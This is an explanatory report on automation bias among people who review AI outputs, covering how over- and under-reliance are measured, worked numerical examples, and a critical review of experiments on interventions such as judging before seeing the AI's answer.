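# Can brief structured questions reduce automation bias in people who review AI outputs?

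## What is automation bias, and how is it measured?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking the available evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of algorithmic advice in hiring, quotes the classic definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Research on automation bias began in aviation and healthcare, where people relied on automated tools long before current AI. Today the person at risk is often a reviewer who must accept, correct or reject an AI system's output before it takes effect.

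A clerk approves invoices after an AI system has read them. The system enters a total of £1,840 where the scan plainly shows £1,480, and the clerk approves £1,840 with the scan open on the same screen. This is a commission error, which means following a wrong output despite evidence against it. A week later, a supplier sends the same invoice twice. The system does not flag the duplicate, and the clerk, who used to catch duplicates by checking the ledger, pays both. This is an omission error, which means missing a problem because the automated aid did not flag it.

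In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a 2017 experiment with software that warns of dangerous prescriptions, participants made both kinds of error, acting on false alerts and overlooking dangerous prescriptions when no alert appeared. Faulty software raised their error count by 86.6%, while working software cut it by 58.8%. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the decision.

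The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. The European Commission's *Article 14* page says providers must supply high-risk systems in a way that lets human overseers "remain aware" of a possible tendency to over-rely on the output. The requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the amending regulation of July 2026 on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database.

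### Why agreeing with an AI is not in itself a bias

Suppose the clerk has to decide whether each invoice is payable. The clerk alone gets 70 in 100 right, the AI gets 90 right, and their mistakes are independent. They will then disagree on 34 invoices in 100, with the AI right on 27 and the clerk right on 7. If the clerk can't tell these two groups apart, the best policy is to side with the AI every time. The clerk will then make 90 correct decisions, 20 more than alone, but will also accept all 10 of the AI's errors. An experimenter who counted only accepted errors would conclude that the clerk had severe automation bias, even though the clerk was doing as well as the available information allowed.

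Discrimination is how well a reviewer tells right outputs from wrong ones, as distinct from how readily they accept outputs in general. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures losses from each separately. It defines a person's reliance level as the probability that they side with the AI when its answer differs from their own. The right level is whatever an ideal reviewer would choose, and it can be very high if the AI is good. Reliance loss comes from siding with the AI too often or too seldom overall, while discrimination loss comes from siding with it on the wrong cases.

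The invoices can show how the split works. The better of the two parties alone, here the AI, scores 90. An ideal reviewer, who reads the evidence on each invoice perfectly but still cannot always be certain, overrides the AI on 6 of the 34 disagreements, is right on 5 of them, and scores 94. The actual clerk overrides 11 times, is right on 5 and wrong on 6, and scores 89. The best possible score with 11 overrides is, say, 93. Guo and colleagues express each loss as a share of the improvement that was there to be had, which is 94 − 90 = 4:

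- reliance loss = (94 − 93) / 4 = 0.25
- discrimination loss = (93 − 89) / 4 = 1

So the clerk does override too often, but most of the damage comes from overriding the wrong invoices.

This resolves a contradiction that Guo and colleagues found in earlier experiments. A person who works with an AI and does worse than the AI alone seems to be under-relying on it, since always deferring would have scored higher. Yet researchers found that the largest loss in score came from accepting wrong outputs, which they called over-reliance. Both descriptions can fit the same person, and the remedies differ. Someone who misjudges how good the AI is may only need to know its accuracy, while someone who knows the accuracy and still relies on it in the wrong cases may need a reason to look harder. Guo and colleagues think interventions that force people to think might help in the second case.

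### The measures in use

Over-reliance is the share of wrong outputs that a reviewer accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right outputs that a reviewer rejects. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes these behaviours from trust, which is a state of mind, because people also follow a system to save time or reduce their workload, even when they do not much trust it.

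Papers define automation bias differently, so the percentages they report may have different denominators. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, gives a formula for over-reliance that divides the number of correct first answers people changed to wrong ones because of the AI by the number of cases in which they initially disagreed with it. From the same data, this formula can give a much lower figure than the share of wrong AI outputs that people accepted.

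The agreement rate, the share of decisions that match the AI's, is easy to collect but not very informative. It does not separate cases in which the AI changed someone's mind from cases in which the person would have given the same answer anyway, and it ignores whether the AI was right. The switch rate is better. It is the share of cases in which the person moved to the AI's answer, among those where their first answer differed from it. Switches to correct answers still need to be separated from switches to wrong ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) had medical experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Across 560 assisted assessments, the experts' estimates crossed a 25% threshold to the AI's side 67 times. In 29 of these they corrected a mistake, and in 38 they gave up a correct judgement. The study divides 38 by 560 and reports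 an automation bias rate of about 7%. But the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert from the start, so the 7% does not measure how often experts gave up a correct judgement when the AI's advice was wrong.

Two measures assess how well a reviewer distinguishes correct AI advice from incorrect advice. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is the share in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where they were initially right and the AI was wrong. A reviewer who always distinguishes correct advice from incorrect advice scores 1 on both.

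For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the advice. A weight of 0 means that they ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it outright. Someone who first says 40, sees advice of 70 and settles on 61 has moved 21 of the 30 points between their estimate and the advice, a weight of 0.7. Whether the move made the estimate more accurate depends on the true value. The error shrinks from 25 to 4 if the true value is 65, but grows from 5 to 16 if it is 45.

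Employers and patients mostly care about final accuracy, the share of decisions that turn out right. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 16 report it, but it cannot show how people arrived at their answers. Thirteen of the experiments report over-reliance and only 8 report under-reliance, so an intervention could look good because nobody counted the correct outputs it led people to reject.

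Most of this literature has two further problems. Switching, relative reliance and weight of advice all require people to answer before they see the AI's advice, as they do in 20 of the 22 experiments. Answering first is also a proposed way to reduce automation bias, so measuring the bias this way may already reduce it. Nearly all the measures also rely on the assumption that an output is simply right or wrong, but Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a large language model's output can be partly correct, or a matter of opinion. For example, a reviewer who keeps four paragraphs of a drafted letter and rewrites the fifth has neither accepted nor rejected it.

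### A prompt that reduces over-reliance and lowers accuracy

Measuring over-reliance alone is not enough to judge an intervention. In an invented example, an AI is right on 90 of 100 cases, and a reviewer who rejects a wrong output always finds the right answer. Without an intervention, the reviewer accepts 8 of the 10 wrong outputs and 88 of the 90 right ones. With an on-screen prompt, such as a question about how the output could be wrong, the reviewer accepts only 5 of the wrong outputs but also only 80 of the right ones. The reviewer's final answers are then right in 85 cases, down from 90 without the prompt.

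| | Right outputs accepted (of 90) | Wrong outputs rejected (of 10) | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prompt | 88 | 2 | 90 |
| With the prompt | 80 | 5 | 85 |

Over-reliance has dropped from 80% to 50%, but the reviewer now makes five more mistakes per hundred cases. This is because under-reliance has risen from about 2% to 11%, and right outputs are nine times as common as wrong ones. Reporting only over-reliance would make the result look like an improvement. The reviewer is now correct in about 85 cases per hundred, while someone who accepted everything without looking would be correct in 90.

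Whether such a prompt pays depends on how often the AI is right. Call that share *p*, and hold the reviewer's acceptance rates fixed. The prompt leads the reviewer to reject 3 more in every 10 wrong outputs, a gain of 0.3 × (1 − *p*) correct decisions per case. It also leads the reviewer to reject 8 more in every 90 right outputs, a loss of (8/90) × *p*. The two balance when

0.3 × (1 − *p*) = (8/90) × *p*

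which gives *p* = 27/35, or about 0.77. If the AI is right less than about 77% of the time, the prompt improves accuracy. If it is right more often, the prompt does harm.

That calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, and often they are not. With the AI right on 90 cases, the prompt prevents 3 accepted errors and causes 8 rejections of right outputs. It is worth having if

3 × (cost of accepting a wrong output) > 8 × (cost of rejecting a right one)

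so accepting a wrong output has to cost more than 8/3, or about 2.7, times as much as rejecting a right one. In plenty of jobs this is a low bar. If a wrongly rejected output only leads to a second look by a colleague, while a wrongly accepted one leads to the wrong drug, the ratio could be in the hundreds. But the bar rises with the quality of the AI. At the same acceptance rates, with an AI that is right on 99 cases in 100, the ratio would have to exceed 29. (The rates would probably not stay the same, since people adjust to how good a system seems.) The sums also leave out the time that the prompt takes, and they assume that every reviewer who rejects a wrong output then gets the answer right, which is generous to the prompt.

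### Telling better discrimination from general caution

Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with judgements under uncertainty, offers a way to check whether the prompt made the reviewer any better at spotting errors. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, use its standard formulas:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

In the invented example, H is the share of right outputs the person accepts, and F is the share of wrong outputs they accept. Z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. The sensitivity, d′, measures how well the person tells right outputs from wrong ones, and it is zero if they accept both equally often. The criterion, c, measures how reluctant the person is to accept outputs, so a lower value means they accept more readily.

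Without the prompt, H is 88/90 and F is 8/10, so d′ is about 1.17 and c about −1.43. With it, H is 80/90 and F is 5/10, so d′ is 1.22 and c is −0.61. The prompt barely changed discrimination and mainly made the reviewer less willing to accept any output, correct or not. A prompt that cut accepted errors from 8 to 5 and kept the 88 correct acceptances would have raised d′ to about 2.0 and correct decisions to 93, which is the kind of effect a designer should look for.

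Experiments show the difference too. Benk and Miller gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. Some saw a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time, some got tools for exploring the evidence without a recommendation, and a control group had no AI. A hit meant spotting a theme that was present, so the criterion (c) describes the evidence people needed before they answered yes. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed detectably between the groups. But all three versions of the recommendation lowered the criterion compared with the control group, while the tools without a recommendation did not detectably lower it. People who knew more about the task had better discrimination, but their criterion was no steadier. With only ten test trials per person, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in d′. The shift in the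 criterion is clearer, and comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed it.

### What happens when people override an AI

People do make errors by rejecting good advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of buying or valuing used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from an AI system that used both the photographs and the technical details. The researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right on exactly 75% of them, as judged by three car experts.

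People overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so an override was more than twice as likely to introduce a mistake as to remove one. This is partly because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. If participants had overridden at random, 75% of their overrides would have been mistakes, and the actual figure was 68%. They overrode about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice, so they still accepted roughly six in ten wrong outputs. These rates give a d′ of only about 0.3. Their decisions were right about 64% of the time, 11 percentage points less than if they had always followed the AI.

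The experiment also varied what people saw. Everyone got the AI's overall advice, and some also got separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, a written explanation, or both. Accuracy rose from 61.8% with the overall advice alone to 66.9% with the fullest display. People with the fullest display followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) and caught fewer errors (35.4% against 43.8%), though the drop in caught errors across the four displays could have been due to chance. This is the reverse of the invented example. People became more accepting of the advice, whether right or wrong, and their accuracy rose because the AI was usually right.

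Agreement among the separate verdicts was a particularly strong cue. When the verdicts agreed, showing them cut the share of wrong advice that people overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%, even though Mishra and colleagues had designed the study so that agreement did not indicate whether the advice was right. The participants were not professionals and got no feedback during the task, so the rates themselves may not apply to a trained reviewer who uses the same system every day.

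### Three kinds of brief intervention

In a "judgement first" procedure, reviewers record an answer before seeing the AI's output. This is partly to limit anchoring, the tendency for the first value or answer people see to influence their later judgement. A counterfactual question asks how the output could be wrong, or what would follow if part of it were different. It resembles an older debiasing instruction, "consider the opposite", which tells people to think of reasons why their present judgement might be false. An accountability cue is a statement or arrangement that leads people to expect to justify their decision to someone.

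Judgement first and counterfactual questions are both cognitive forcing functions, which are steps in a procedure or interface that make a person think before going on. People differ in how much they like effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition and measure with a questionnaire. Ibrahim and colleagues note that people who score low on it are more likely to over-rely on AI. These people may therefore need forcing functions most and also be the least inclined to use them well.

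Many of the experiments on these interventions are small, so it matters whether anyone has repeated them. A direct replication uses the same method with new participants, while a conceptual replication tests the same claim with a different task or method. Without either, a weak effect can look dependable for years because of publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often than others.

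## How often do reviewers accept wrong AI outputs, and why?

In the experiments below, people miss from under a fifth to about four-fifths of an AI's errors. How hard an error is to see seems to matter most.

The broadest data, from July and August 2026, are in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 416 online raters made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 questions like those that come up in overseeing AI systems, such as whether a chatbot's last message is deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. Some raters worked alone. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order, each with a short rationale. A third group worked through subtasks that Gemini 3 Flash had set out and usually filled in. Three raters answered each question in each condition, and their most common answer counted as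 their joint answer.

On questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered by itself, groups without help were right 36.7% of the time and groups with Sonnet's help only 20.6%. With Gemini the figure fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On questions that the model got right, accuracy rose, by 7.3 percentage points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the questions, so the net effect of its help was

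0.347 × (−16.1) + 0.653 × 7.3 ≈ −0.8 points

Overall accuracy duly went from 62.5% to 61.7%, a small change given how many fewer of the AI's errors the raters were correcting. (With Gemini's help it was 64.5%.)

Raters often passed over the right answer even when it was among Sonnet's candidates. When the model's top-ranked candidate was wrong and another was right, raters who picked a candidate chose the right one only 11% of the time on the deception questions, and 16% on questions about which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Picking at random would have been more accurate. The interface hid the model's ranking, so raters weren't simply taking the top answer. The rationales for the wrong answers may have been more persuasive, or the same answers may look plausible to both people and models. Accuracy also fell on detailed but unsafe plans for household robots, where a missed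 error could hurt someone, from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

These figures need some care because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned raters at random, so the raters themselves may have differed. They also counted an "AI error" when the model answered wrongly on its own, sometimes with a web search that the assisting version lacked, so raters did not always see that wrong answer. Groups without any help still failed on nearly two-thirds of the questions that the AI got wrong.

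### Checking an AI's figures against the source

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers planted the errors, imitating ones that language models had made on the same task. Each person saw ten tables, each with the AI's value and the rules for a valid value, and marked the value as correct or incorrect. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, and four of those seven values were wrong.

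People judged about two-thirds of the values correctly. They caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of values copied from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules to spot, even though the rules were on the screen. On one table the AI's value was right, but people had to know an accounting distinction to recognise this, and only 21% judged it correctly.

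About half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked one as wrong. They accepted more wrong values than the other participants, but also rejected fewer right ones. Their accuracy was if anything slightly higher (68% against 66%), and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra typing seems to have made people more reluctant to reject any value, without clearly changing how well they told right values from wrong ones, although the paper's abstract presents the effect as a harm.

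Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. The attitude data cover only the 1,230 participants who had answered a survey a week earlier. Participants who were sceptical of AI accepted fewer wrong values and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct ones. More than half of the scored values were wrong, so scepticism was bound to improve accuracy, but it might not with a more accurate AI. People who took longer caught more errors but also rejected more correct values. A bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference, and neither did whether the first three values were all correct or all wrong.

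People may defer even more when they choose between job candidates. In an experiment described in the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants showed little bias when choosing without AI, but followed a severely biased simulated AI's picks around 90% of the time.

### Earlier experiments with radiologists and simulated flights

Professionals miss errors too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026)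 treats such evidence as suggestive rather than conclusive because it comes from single studies or simulated readings. The mammography figures also compare cases with right and wrong suggestions, not readings with and without an AI, so part of the drop could reflect harder cases.

A much older experiment does include a group without an aid. In *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, Skitka describes 80 students who each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a target centred while watching gauges and a map, and they had to press a button in response to 100 events over the session. Half the students had an aid that announced events and gave instructions on what to press. The researchers warned them that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. The aid failed to announce six of the events and gave a wrong instruction on six more.

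Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. But they responded correctly to an average of 88.67 of all 100 events, compared with 83.68 for students without the aid. The aid introduced new errors but improved performance overall, at least if every event mattered equally.

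The report's figures for the unannounced events do not quite agree with each other. It gives accuracy on them as 65% with the aid and 97% without. Missing 0.18 of six does come to 97% correct, but missing 2.44 of six comes to 59%. The mean is probably the figure to trust, because it fits the other results. Students with the aid got 83.03 of the 88 ordinary events right, and

83.03 + (6 − 2.44) + (6 − 3.92) = 88.67

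which is exactly the reported total. The 65% may be a slip: it happens to be the share of wrong instructions that students followed.

### Five explanations and the remedies they imply

A brief question can reduce these errors only if it addresses their causes. Researchers have offered at least five explanations for them, and each implies a different remedy.

| Why the reviewer accepts the error | What should help | What should do little |
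|---|---|---|
| Does not look at other evidence | A step that the reviewer can't complete without looking | More information about how the AI works |
| Looks, but gives the evidence too little weight | Stating how reliable the AI and the other evidence are | Showing the same evidence more prominently |
| Is anchored on the AI's answer | Recording an answer before seeing the output | A reminder to check, shown with the output |
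| Judges that checking isn't worth the effort | Making checks cheaper, or errors more costly to the reviewer | An extra step that makes checking no easier |
| Lacks the skill to see the error | Training, reference material or a different reviewer | Asking the reviewer to think harder |

More than one of these can be true of the same person, and the mix probably changes from task to task.

### Do reviewers look at the other evidence?

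Skitka tested whether people follow wrong computer advice because they don't check other evidence or because they check it and discount it. In three scenario studies, with 70, 69 and 61 students, a computer and a set of gauges disagreed about an aircraft engine, a car or a nuclear reactor. Each student read both recommendations and how often each source was right (for example, 50% of the time for the computer and 80% for the gauges), then chose which to follow. Following the computer scored +1 and following the gauges −1, so the average should be above zero if people discount the gauges in favor of the computer. The averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04, all effectively zero. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulation had followed wrong instructions because they had not checked the gauges.

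That is reasonable, but the scenarios told people exactly how reliable each source was. Real reviewers rarely know this, and not knowing might lead them to discount what they see. An average of zero can also hide opposite leanings. In the aircraft study, some students tended to follow the computer and others the gauges.

Students in the reactor study also showed a bias towards action, leaning towards whichever source indicated a shutdown. The average was 0.36 when that source was the computer and −0.38 when it was the gauges. The aid in the flight simulation usually prompted people to act, so some of the commission errors there may have come from a preference for acting over doing nothing.

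Some of the other results also suggest that failing to look isn't the whole problem. If it were, a reminder should have helped, but adding the word "Verify" to the aid's instructions made no difference in a later flight experiment. In the emissions study, the source table was on the same screen as the AI's value, and people spent an average of just under a minute on each screen, whether the value was right or wrong. It seems unlikely that most of those who missed the rule-based errors never looked at the table.

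### Does it matter that the advice comes from an AI?

Anchoring would make people stay close to a suggested answer whoever suggested it. In an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*) showed each teacher one piece of student work with its five answers already marked as correct or incorrect and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. The fair grade was 8 for some teachers and 2 for others, so the proposal was three points too harsh or too lenient. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the proposed grade came from a colleague or from an AI.

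When teachers were told that a colleague had proposed the grade, their final grades were still an average of 1.4 points from the fair grade in the harsh case and 1.9 points in the lenient case. Keeping the proposed 5 would have left them 3 points away. So people left much of a visible error in place even without automation. This is consistent with anchoring but doesn't prove it, because no group graded the work without a proposal. Some teachers may not have thought that the grade should depend on the number of correct answers.

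The AI label widened the average gap only when the proposal was harsh, from 1.39 points with the colleague's label to 1.59. The paper's headline figure, a 22% larger gap, is based on a difference of 0.30 points after adjusting for the teachers' backgrounds and counties. The unadjusted increase is about 14%. When the proposal was lenient, the gap was 1.81 points with the AI label and 1.93 with the colleague's, a difference that could easily be chance. This counts against the idea that people defer to machines simply because they are machines. Reviewers may be more willing to accept harsh proposals from an AI than from a colleague, but about equally willing to correct lenient ones.

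Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers deferred to the harsh AI because they thought it competent. This is hard to reconcile with their data, in which teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's in both cases. Teachers also gave these ratings after grading, so the ratings may partly be justifications for the grades.

People can also give an AI's advice too little weight. In an online fact-checking experiment, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) found that participants under-responded to AI predictions. Overconfidence in their own information contributed to this more than the other causes examined. The same participants put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. A reviewer can therefore underuse AI advice overall and still stop checking when a confident prediction is wrong.

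### Is checking worth the effort?

According to the effort account, people skip checks because checking seems to take more effort than it is worth. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this in five studies with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the mazes were hard, showing an explanation reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the AI's answer, presumably because following the explanation was easier than solving the maze. Over-reliance increased when the explanation was hard to follow and decreased when people were paid a bonus for correct answers. The researchers conclude that over-reliance is at least partly "a strategic choice".

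A simple inequality shows the logic. A reviewer who cares only about his or her own costs should check an output when

*q* × *s* × *L* > *c*

where *q* is the chance that the output is wrong, *s* the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* the cost to the reviewer of letting it through and *c* the cost of the check. Suppose the AI misreads one invoice in 20, a one-minute check finds 60% of the errors, and each missed error costs the clerk ten minutes of sorting out later. A check then saves 0.05 × 0.6 × 10 = 0.3 minutes on average and costs a whole minute, so the clerk is better off skipping it. The employer, who may have overpaid by £360, might see it differently. If the AI misread one invoice in five, the check would save 1.2 minutes and be worth making.

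On this account, people check less as the AI improves, and they are often right to. A question could raise *s* or lower *c* by telling the clerk where to look, but one that only takes up time does neither, and the clerk has every reason to answer as quickly as possible.

The typing requirement in the emissions study fits this account well, since it made rejecting more work and people rejected less. The bonus in the same study had no effect, which looks like evidence against the account, but the test was weak. Only the most accurate tenth received the £0.75, so the average participant could expect about 7.5 pence on top of the £1.95 for doing the task. Many people may also have been trying already and still been unable to see the errors.

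### Errors that reviewers can't see

Reviewers caught 82% of mistyped figures but only 31% of rule-based errors, which is the plainest evidence that skill matters. The same people used the same interface for both, but they only had to compare two numbers to catch a mistyped figure, whereas they had to understand a definition to catch a rule-based error. Gaps in knowledge also cause errors in medicine without AI, and Sánchez notes that they contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as cognitive biases do.

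But unskilled reviewers also miss errors they could have caught on their own. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers looked at the same 20 brain scans with and without an AI's annotations, some of which marked harmless features as aneurysms. On the scans with these false annotations, inexperienced readers gave the correct rating of "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 correct readings to 14, and very experienced readers had 19 both times. With only nine readers, much of the difference between groups could come from individual readers.

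The inexperienced readers were about as accurate as the experts on these scans until the AI disagreed with them, when they abandoned 12 correct readings. A brief question might prevent this kind of error, since the readers could evidently read those scans correctly on their own. Asking them to reconsider would probably not have helped much with the 11 readings they got wrong without any AI.

A similar split applies to the oversight questions Shi and colleagues used. If Sonnet's help caused the drop from 36.7% to 20.6%, a prompt that fully removed its influence would recover about 16 percentage points. Raters would still fail on 63% of the questions the AI got wrong, unless the prompt also made them better judges than they were on their own.

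## Does it help to judge the case before seeing the AI's output?

Experiments only weakly support asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the AI's output, although there are good reasons to expect it to work. It seems an obvious remedy for reviewers like the inexperienced scan readers, who gave up correct readings when the AI disagreed. In the best-known experiment, three forcing designs, including judging first, together reduced over-reliance but did not improve overall accuracy. In the closest test of judging first by itself, people were about as accurate as when they saw the AI's answer from the start, but they made more of the same mistakes as the AI.

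### How a first answer could help

Suppose a clerk's screen shows a scanned invoice and an empty box for the total. The clerk reads the scan and types £1,480, and the screen then shows that the AI read £1,840. The AI's figure could not anchor the clerk's reading because it was hidden until then. The clerk also had to look at the scan to fill in the box, which a reminder to check does not guarantee. The software can then detect the mismatch and prompt the clerk to resolve it before anyone pays the invoice.

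Judging the case first doesn't always prevent errors. A clerk who knows that the AI's figure is coming may type the first number that looks plausible. Even a clerk who reads the invoice carefully may drop a correct answer when the AI shows a different one. If a smudge makes both the clerk and the AI misread the total as £1,840, their figures match and the clerk becomes more confident in the wrong number. A first answer also covers only the question on the screen, so typing in totals won't help the clerk notice that the same invoice arrived last week.

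Judging the case first also uses up some of the time the AI was meant to save. A full first answer takes a few seconds for an invoice total, but for a ten-page summary it would mean writing the summary. The reviewer would have to commit to something smaller, such as a list of points a good summary must contain. It is unclear how well a smaller commitment like this would work, because the experiments below all use short, well-defined questions.

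### How much an independent estimate is worth

There is also a statistical argument for keeping the two judgements apart. Suppose that a person and an AI estimate the same quantity. Neither is biased, and they are equally good, so the errors of each have the same variance, *s*². Their errors have a correlation of *r*, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always make the same mistake. The error of their average is half the sum of the two errors, so

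variance of the average = (*s*² + *s*² + 2*rs*²) / 4 = *s*²(1 + *r*) / 2

If each has a typical error (a standard deviation) of 10 points, *s*² is 100. When *r* is 0.2, the average has a variance of 60 and a typical error of 7.7 points, so averaging removes almost a quarter of the error. When *r* is 0.9, the variance is 95 and the typical error is 9.7 points, a reduction of less than 3%.

Anchoring raises *r*, because an estimate made after seeing the AI's figure contains part of the AI's error. For example, a person whose own errors are independent of the AI's might move 60% of the way to the AI's figure before writing anything down. If a manager then averages the written estimate with the AI's, believing they are separate opinions, the AI gets 80% of the weight. The typical error is then 8.2 points, compared with 7.1 if the manager had averaged the AI's figure with the person's original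 estimate.

Recording a first estimate preserves the person's independent information, but someone still has to combine it well with the AI's output. *Stuck on Suggestions* cites research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards advice on average, although 50% would generally be reasonable for well-meant, independent advice. This increases the error fairly little. In the example with *r* at 0.2, giving the AI 30% of the weight produces a typical error of 8.1 points, compared with 7.7 for equal weights.

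A bigger problem is that the person and the AI are often not equally accurate. If the person's typical error is 20 points and the AI's is 10, and their errors are independent, the plain average has a typical error of 11.2, which is worse than using the AI alone. Giving the AI 80% of the weight lowers the error to 8.9, so the person's estimate can still help, but only if it gets about the right weight, and reviewers rarely know what that is.

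Many reviews end in a yes or a no, so reviewers can't average their own answer with the AI's. Answering first then helps only if they can tell when to accept the AI's answer over their own.

### The experiment that made the case for forcing designs

AI researchers borrowed cognitive forcing functions from clinical medicine. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested them on people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For each photograph of a meal, participants chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour, each from a list of about ten.

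A simulated AI suggested answers and explained them with estimates of carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity. It was right on 75% of the questions. On the rest, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else, so a person who looked at the plate had a fair chance of noticing the mistake.

Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and explanation straight away, and one of these also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. Three forcing designs delayed the suggestion:

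- In the "update" design, participants answered without help, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer. This is judgement first.
- In the "wait" design, participants spent 30 seconds looking at a message that the AI was processing the image.
- In the "on demand" design, the suggestion appeared only if participants clicked a button to see it.

Another condition had no AI. Each person worked under two conditions and answered 12 scored questions in each. The AI was wrong on three of the 12. The analysis covers 199 of the 260 people recruited. It excludes 49 who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate and 12 who saw only exploratory designs.

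The clearest results are for the first choice, the ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: person chose correctly | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: person followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI right: person chose correctly (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| All questions: person chose correctly | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs cut the error rate from 92% to 73%. People with no AI still did better, with an error rate of 51%.

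Buçinca and colleagues do not give separate results for the questions that the AI got right, so the third row is an estimate from the others. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, accuracy on the rest follows from

overall accuracy = 0.25 × (accuracy when AI wrong) + 0.75 × (accuracy when AI right)

Accuracy when the AI was right comes to (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 = 0.67 for the forcing designs and 0.72 for the ordinary designs. The error rate on these questions therefore seems to have risen from about 28% to 33%. The published averages have standard errors of 2 to 3 percentage points, so the true loss could be larger, or close to zero. But a gain of 19 points on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points, and it rose by only 1. Something probably offset the gain, and the most obvious explanation is that people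 followed fewer correct suggestions.

When the AI was wrong, the share of fully correct answers, with both the right ingredient and the best replacement, rose from 3% with the ordinary designs to 9% with the forcing designs. With no AI, it was 18%. The share of people who adopted the AI's complete wrong answer fell only from 30% to 26%, which could be chance. The well-known claim that forcing reduces over-reliance is therefore based on the first of the two choices, which was the ingredient.

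These figures pool all three forcing designs, so they don't isolate the effect of answering first. The researchers found no significant differences among the three, but the groups were small, so they could have missed a real difference. The experiment can't show that answering first works better than a 30-second wait, or even that it works by itself.

According to the paper's abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, but the differences in average ratings were modest. On five-point scales, people rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64). The differences in how much they liked the system (3.62 against 3.78), trusted it (3.72 against 3.91) or found the task difficult (2.84 against 2.86) were all small enough to be due to chance. The pattern was clearer across individuals. Those who did better when the AI was wrong tended to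 like and trust it less, which may simply be because they had noticed its mistakes.

### Later tests

The benefit has not reliably appeared in other tasks. Vejandla, Ray and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing interventions on 373 people making decisions about mental health emergencies. According to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026), none of them reduced the bias that came from the AI's recommendations about the risk of violence. Biased recommendations are a special kind of wrong output, so the interventions may still reduce other errors, but the result is evidence against a general benefit.

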